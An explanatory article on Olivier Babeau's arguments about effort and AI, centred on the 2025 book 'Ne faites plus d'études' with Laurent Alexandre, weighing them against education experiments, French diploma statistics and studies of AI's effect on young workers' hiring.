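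Surveys give mixed support for a general decline in effort. In Ifop's *Les Français, l’effort et la fatigue* (2022), 41 percent of respondents felt more tired after physical effort than before the Covid crisis, 5 percent felt less tired and 54 percent noticed no change. The pollsters linked the loss of motivation to the pandemic, which is a different cause from comfort and may be temporary. The survey relied on people's memory of how tired they used to be.

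The complaint about the young is much older than smartphones. *Les jeunes au travail* (2024), published in La Grande Conversation, the review of the centre-left think tank Terra Nova, notes that French employers surveyed in 1972 already said young workers lacked their elders' love of work. Its own data showed that young employees were committed and ambitious. This counts against Babeau's picture of a society that has come to distrust effort, but it does not refute him, since people can want to do well at work and still have a shorter attention span.

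His claim about AI is easier to test, because researchers can give the tool to some students and not to others. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, and a control group had only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. When all the pupils then took an exam without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the control group.

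The first result is what Babeau fears: the pupils let the machine do the exercise and did not learn to do it themselves. The second is harder to reconcile with a theory that ease itself is harmful. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Kestin and colleagues, is even harder to reconcile with it. They taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor designed to make them work through each step. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

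Both experiments were too short to show what ten years of relying on AI does to a person's willingness to try, but they do show that the design of the tool matters a great deal. Casilli made the same point in his 2024 interview with Le Nouvel Obs, saying that a device sold to keep children occupied will not affect them in the same way as one made to help them learn. A student alone with an ordinary chatbot still has to choose the harder way of using it, so Babeau's concern with self-discipline is justified in that case.

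## Ne faites plus d'études: the 2025 book on AI and higher education

In October 2025, Babeau and Laurent Alexandre, with whom he had launched the Institut Sapiens, published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying") with the Paris publisher Buchet-Chastel. The book is subtitled "Apprendre autrement à l'ère de l'IA" ("Learning differently in the age of AI"). It appeared a few months after *L'Ère de la flemme*, Babeau's warning about comfort and lost effort.

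Alexandre had been attacking the education system for longer than Babeau. In *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences", 2017), he argued that schools were not preparing children to live alongside AI. The institute they founded, Institut Sapiens, had been less radical. As its title suggests, *Le renouveau industriel passera par un enseignement technologique d'excellence* (2021), published by the institute, called for first-rate technical teaching to revive French industry, which meant improving courses rather than leaving them.

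### The argument

Babeau and Alexandre argue that AI gives anyone, for little or no money, answers that people once had to buy from a lawyer, an engineer or an analyst. They add that knowledge goes out of date faster, so part of a five-year course may be useless before the student finishes it, and that employers learn less from a diploma than they used to about a candidate's ability. They conclude that long degrees are no longer worthwhile.

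The claim about expertise has held up well, since AI now does work in programming and mathematics that used to take years of training. It is less clear what students should do about it. When a product becomes cheap, its sellers lose, but people who know how to use it gain. A graduate who can spot when an AI has misread a contract may be worth more than before. Babeau himself wrote in 2019 that workers who complement AI would be sought after and overpaid. The book's argument works only if universities are bad at producing such people or there is a quicker way to become one.

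The financial return on a degree depends on how quickly knowledge ages, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose five years of study cost a student 100,000 euros in lost wages, and the degree then adds 10,000 euros a year to their pay. The student breaks even after ten years. If the extra pay halves every ten years, breaking even takes about seventeen years. If it halves every five years, it totals at most about 72,000 euros, so the student never recovers the lost wages, however long the career lasts.

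But a degree's pay advantage can last even if the knowledge it taught ages quickly. A degree often leads to a better first job, which leads to a better second one, long after the graduate has forgotten the lectures. Fast ageing is also a problem for short courses, the alternative to a degree. A short course on this year's AI tools will probably be out of date sooner than a course in statistics.

The point about employers draws on Michael Spence's 1973 finding that a diploma can raise pay even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to obtain. The diploma then serves as a signal of ability. AI weakens this signal when students hand in work that a chatbot wrote. The historian Christian Henriot, writing in Le Monde (2026), also thinks the old university is finished, but he would repair the diploma. He proposes one setting where students may use AI to learn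 and a secured one where examiners check what they can do. The diploma would become the last of these checks instead of a total of accumulated credits. Employers could then learn more from a degree than they do now, particularly when anyone can produce a polished application letter.

### Teaching oneself

In *Laurent Alexandre*, an interview for the Belgian site 21News, the journalist Nicolas de Pape summarizes Alexandre's alternative as self-teaching, very short courses and a "choreographic mastery" of AI. The last phrase presumably means directing several AI systems at once, as a choreographer directs dancers.

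Self-teaching is hard to reconcile with Babeau's previous book. If comfort has made people less able to persevere, few eighteen-year-olds will study alone for years with no timetable, classmates or exam. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in 2019 that only about 3 percent of the people who enrolled in Harvard's and MIT's free online courses finished them, though many had signed up out of curiosity. An AI tutor that answers questions may hold people's attention better than a recorded lecture, but the pupils in the Turkish experiment who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam, even though they had teachers.

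Short courses can replace degrees only if employers accept them. Google offers its Career Certificates as an alternative to a first university degree and, according to The Conversation's *Classes prépas* (2026), promises holders the same kind of job interview as graduates. Other large firms have also relaxed their degree requirements, though employers that do so may still prefer candidates with degrees. In the United States, the change has had less effect than the announcements implied. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School estimated in 2024 that relaxed requirements had affected fewer than one in 700 hires in 2023.

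### How literally to take the title

The title was probably meant to provoke. The subtitle softens it with advice to learn differently, and even a very short course is a form of study. Babeau remained a university professor. He had long given students a milder version of the message in his lectures, telling them that employers would choose between them based on what they did outside class, which assumed they would all have the degree.

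The title is more than a joke, though. The authors think most young people should be wary of committing to five years of study, and this, rather than a plea for livelier teaching, is the book's main point.

Alexandre takes the title more literally than the subtitle does. He told de Pape that if he were eighteen he would start a company immediately. He also said universities were sending "our children" to the slaughter, because their courses and the jobs they lead to are completely out of step with the technology. By 2026 he was predicting that AI would surpass the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027, which helps explain his urgency. These statements are Alexandre's and do not necessarily reflect the views of Babeau, his co-author.

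In the same interview Alexandre blames universities for admitting young people who were not clever or brave enough to be there, and he says today's world is not made for the lazy. This complaint is different from the one about AI, and a reader needs to know which is the real problem because they lead to opposite choices. If the problem is that universities take everybody, selective courses should keep their value and a good student would do well to apply for one, but selection doesn't help if AI makes the content obsolete.

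Some people inside the system share part of the complaint about admissions. In Marianne's *Tout le monde critique Parcoursup mais c'est le système universitaire qui est à bout de souffle* (2026), an article on the national admissions platform and the exhausted universities, Thierry Coulhon says it is not reasonable to send a whole age group to university. Coulhon, who advised President Macron on higher education and now heads the Institut polytechnique de Paris, would admit students only to courses where they have a chance of succeeding, especially vocational ones. His account of the problem is more practical than Alexandre's remarks about courage. He says the courses he favours are expensive and hard to set up, and that few academics want to teach them because the students need close supervision.

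### Founders who dropped out

Founders such as Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg are weak evidence for skipping university, though people who advise the young to skip it often cite them. Both left Harvard, but only after it had admitted them and they had met early colleagues there. People who dropped out to start a company and failed are rarely profiled. To judge the effect of dropping out, one would have to follow all dropouts and compare them with similar students who stayed.

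Data on founders in general do not support starting a company at eighteen. In a 2020 study of American administrative records covering 2.7 million founders, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that those behind the fastest-growing 0.1% of new firms were 45 years old on average when they started. Founders with experience in the same industry were much more likely to succeed. AI may now supply some of that experience and let one person do the work of a team, as defenders of the book could argue, but 45-year-olds would still be among the founders best placed to benefit, because they can use the same tools and already know the customers.

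### The quarrel with the classes préparatoires

The book drew a reaction from the classes préparatoires, the intensive courses, usually two years long, that prepare students for the entrance examinations of the grandes écoles. After it came out, Major Prépa, a website for these students, organised a filmed debate between Babeau and three other speakers, including Frédéric Munier, who teaches geopolitics, and Olivier Sarfati, the founder of a private classe préparatoire. The organisers' description, which appears in Video Highlight's *L'IA rend la prépa et les écoles inutiles ?*, presents the debate as being about the future of these classes, the grandes écoles and French education generally. The host was not neutral, since the same description advertises Major Prépa's own programme for doing well at school and getting through higher education. Babeau is himself a graduate of two grandes écoles.

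Andreas Kaplan, president of a German university of logistics and also affiliated with the business school ESCP, makes the case for these classes in The Conversation. He does not discuss the book, but he accepts one of its premises, that knowledge becomes obsolete, and draws the opposite conclusion. If facts lose their value, he says, the ability to organise them, use them and keep learning matters most. Students on the business track study mathematics, geopolitics, languages and philosophy in the same week, so they get used to changing how they reason. They learn to break a problem into parts and defend a position. The heavy workload also forces them to set priorities and cope with bad marks.

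Kaplan admits that the classes have old-fashioned habits, such as handwritten exams, heavy lecturing and constant ranking, and that foreign employers rarely know what the classes are. Handwritten exams are more useful than they were ten years ago, because a student cannot pass one with a chatbot.

Kaplan's argument also has a gap, because he doesn't compare students in these classes with equally good pupils who went elsewhere. He therefore can't separate what the classes teach from whom they admit. About 87,000 students attended the classes at the start of the 2025 academic year. They had been selected largely on their school results, and many would probably have been quick and hard-working anyway. Kaplan also has a professional interest in the answer, since ESCP recruits from these classes. ESCP looks for resilience and leadership in other ways as well, including a special admissions competition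 in which candidates cook in groups and build Lego blind.

The classes préparatoires nevertheless fit Babeau's ideas better than self-teaching. He has praised effort, delayed gratification and general culture for years, and these classes provide two supervised years of all three. But they do little to address the book's complaint about how long studies take, because students then spend about three more years at a grande école. They also admit only a small share of each age group, so they do little for most of the readers the title addresses.

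### What degrees are worth in France

The researchers' union SNCS (2026) responds to the claim that AI makes studies obsolete, which it attributes to neoliberals, but doesn't name the book. It points to the gap in unemployment between people with and without diplomas, and repeats sociologists' formula that diplomas are less and less sufficient but more and more necessary. The union has a stake because it represents people who work in public research, but the formula describes the French figures well.

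The most useful recent figures come from the statistics office, Insee (2026), which looked at people who were 26 or 27 in 2023 and had obtained the highest diploma they had tried for. Among them, 92 percent of engineering and business school graduates were in work, as were 90 percent of those with a master's degree. The share was 87 percent for holders of the vocational baccalauréat, a school-leaving diploma that prepares pupils for a trade, and 83 percent for holders of the CAP, a shorter trade certificate. It was only 77 percent for people who had stopped after a general or technological baccalauréat.

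These figures give Babeau and Alexandre's argument some support, since a master's degree takes five years more than a vocational baccalauréat and goes with an employment rate only three points higher. But they count against the advice in the title. The pupils most likely to read the book, or to have parents who do, are taking the general baccalauréat, and those who stopped there had the lowest employment rate of all. That diploma prepares pupils for further study and teaches no trade. Someone who wants to study less would do better to choose a short vocational course than to stop at the general baccalauréat.

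The numbers leave out everyone who enrolled and failed, so they make each course look safer than it is for a student who may not finish. The groups also differ in family background and school results, and employment figures don't measure pay. According to the OECD, adults with a higher-education qualification in its member countries earn on average about 50% more than those who stopped at the end of secondary school. The CAE, a council of economists that advises the French prime minister, also links degrees to higher pay and better protection against unemployment, though it warns that its data are limited. Part of the difference would exist without the degree, because people who get one tend to have had better marks and richer parents.

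*Ne faites plus d'études* argues, with some justification, that a diploma distinguishes people less than it used to, but this began before generative AI, as more people obtained one. The number of master's graduates rose from 57,000 in 2005 to 140,000 in 2020, according to Insee figures in Le Monde (2024). Business schools multiplied their output by 2.4 between 2000 and 2015. The newspaper reports that this growth affected graduates' entry into working life.

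The Conversation's *Development of higher education* points out that whether longer studies give people more skills is a separate question from what they add on the job market. France had 2.16 million students in 2000 and now has close to 3 million. If a degree is mostly a signal, a student gains by staying on, but the country may waste money when everybody does. The authors could then be right about education policy and still give bad advice to an individual, who must compete with candidates who stayed on.

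### AI and the first job

Hiring of young French graduates slowed unevenly in 2025. A specialist in graduate recruitment told Le Monde (2025) that the grandes écoles had hardly been affected, but that people with five years of higher education had been as a whole. She said that support jobs suffer most when the market tightens, especially in communications and, to a lesser degree, marketing. Sales staff and management controllers remained in demand. AI can do much of the work in communications, but firms also cut communications jobs first in any downturn, so her remarks do not show that AI was responsible.

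A better test needs data on workers' jobs and ages. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published such a test, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared changes in employment by age group. They compared workers within the same firm to avoid attributing a firm's general troubles to AI.

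After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Among software developers of that age, it was almost 20 percent below its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed stable or grew. The losses appeared where people use AI to replace tasks, not where they use it mainly for assistance. Pay barely changed, so firms seem to have responded by hiring fewer beginners.

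That supports the authors' alarm about the jobs universities prepare people for, but gives much weaker support to their advice. The study sorts workers by occupation and age, and does not compare graduates with otherwise similar people who skipped university. Experience seems to protect older workers, but someone who leaves education at eighteen also needs a first job and has even less experience than a graduate. The finding makes a good case for *alternance*, the French system in which students divide their time between a course and an employer, because they finish with a diploma and some experience.

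Evidence from Europe was less alarming. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either up to 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. But their averages covered workers of all ages, so a fall in entry-level hiring could be hard to see, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

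### Past returns and future ones

The book makes a forecast, so none of the French figures can refute it. The people Insee found in work in 2023 mostly left school around 2015, and employers hired many of them before ChatGPT existed. A student who began a five-year course in autumn 2025 will finish in 2030 and may still be working in 2070. If AI changes what employers pay for, the earnings of older graduates will be a poor guide to that student's.

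The return on a degree depends on how graduates fare compared with people without degrees, so AI can hurt graduates without making a degree a bad choice if it hurts everyone else as much. Computers also took over office work that had required training, yet in the United States the pay advantage of graduates grew from the 1980s onwards. AI may well break that pattern, since it affects much more of graduates' own work. But to recommend leaving education, the authors need to show that people without degrees will do better relative to graduates, and falling demand for junior developers does not show that.

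A year of a master's course at a French public university costs about 250 euros in fees, so a student there mainly risks losing time and wages. A private business school can charge 15,000 euros a year or more, so the book's warning deserves to be taken seriously there, especially if the school is not selective. Skipping a degree is also risky if the book's forecast is wrong, because going back to study at thirty, with rent to pay, is much harder than leaving a course after one year.

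Young people who passed the baccalauréat in 2025 will reach the age group in Insee's comparison in about 2033. Babeau and Alexandre will have been right if, by then, those who stopped studying after the baccalauréat are as likely to have a job as those with a master's degree, and earn as much. In 2023 the gap in employment between the two groups was thirteen points.
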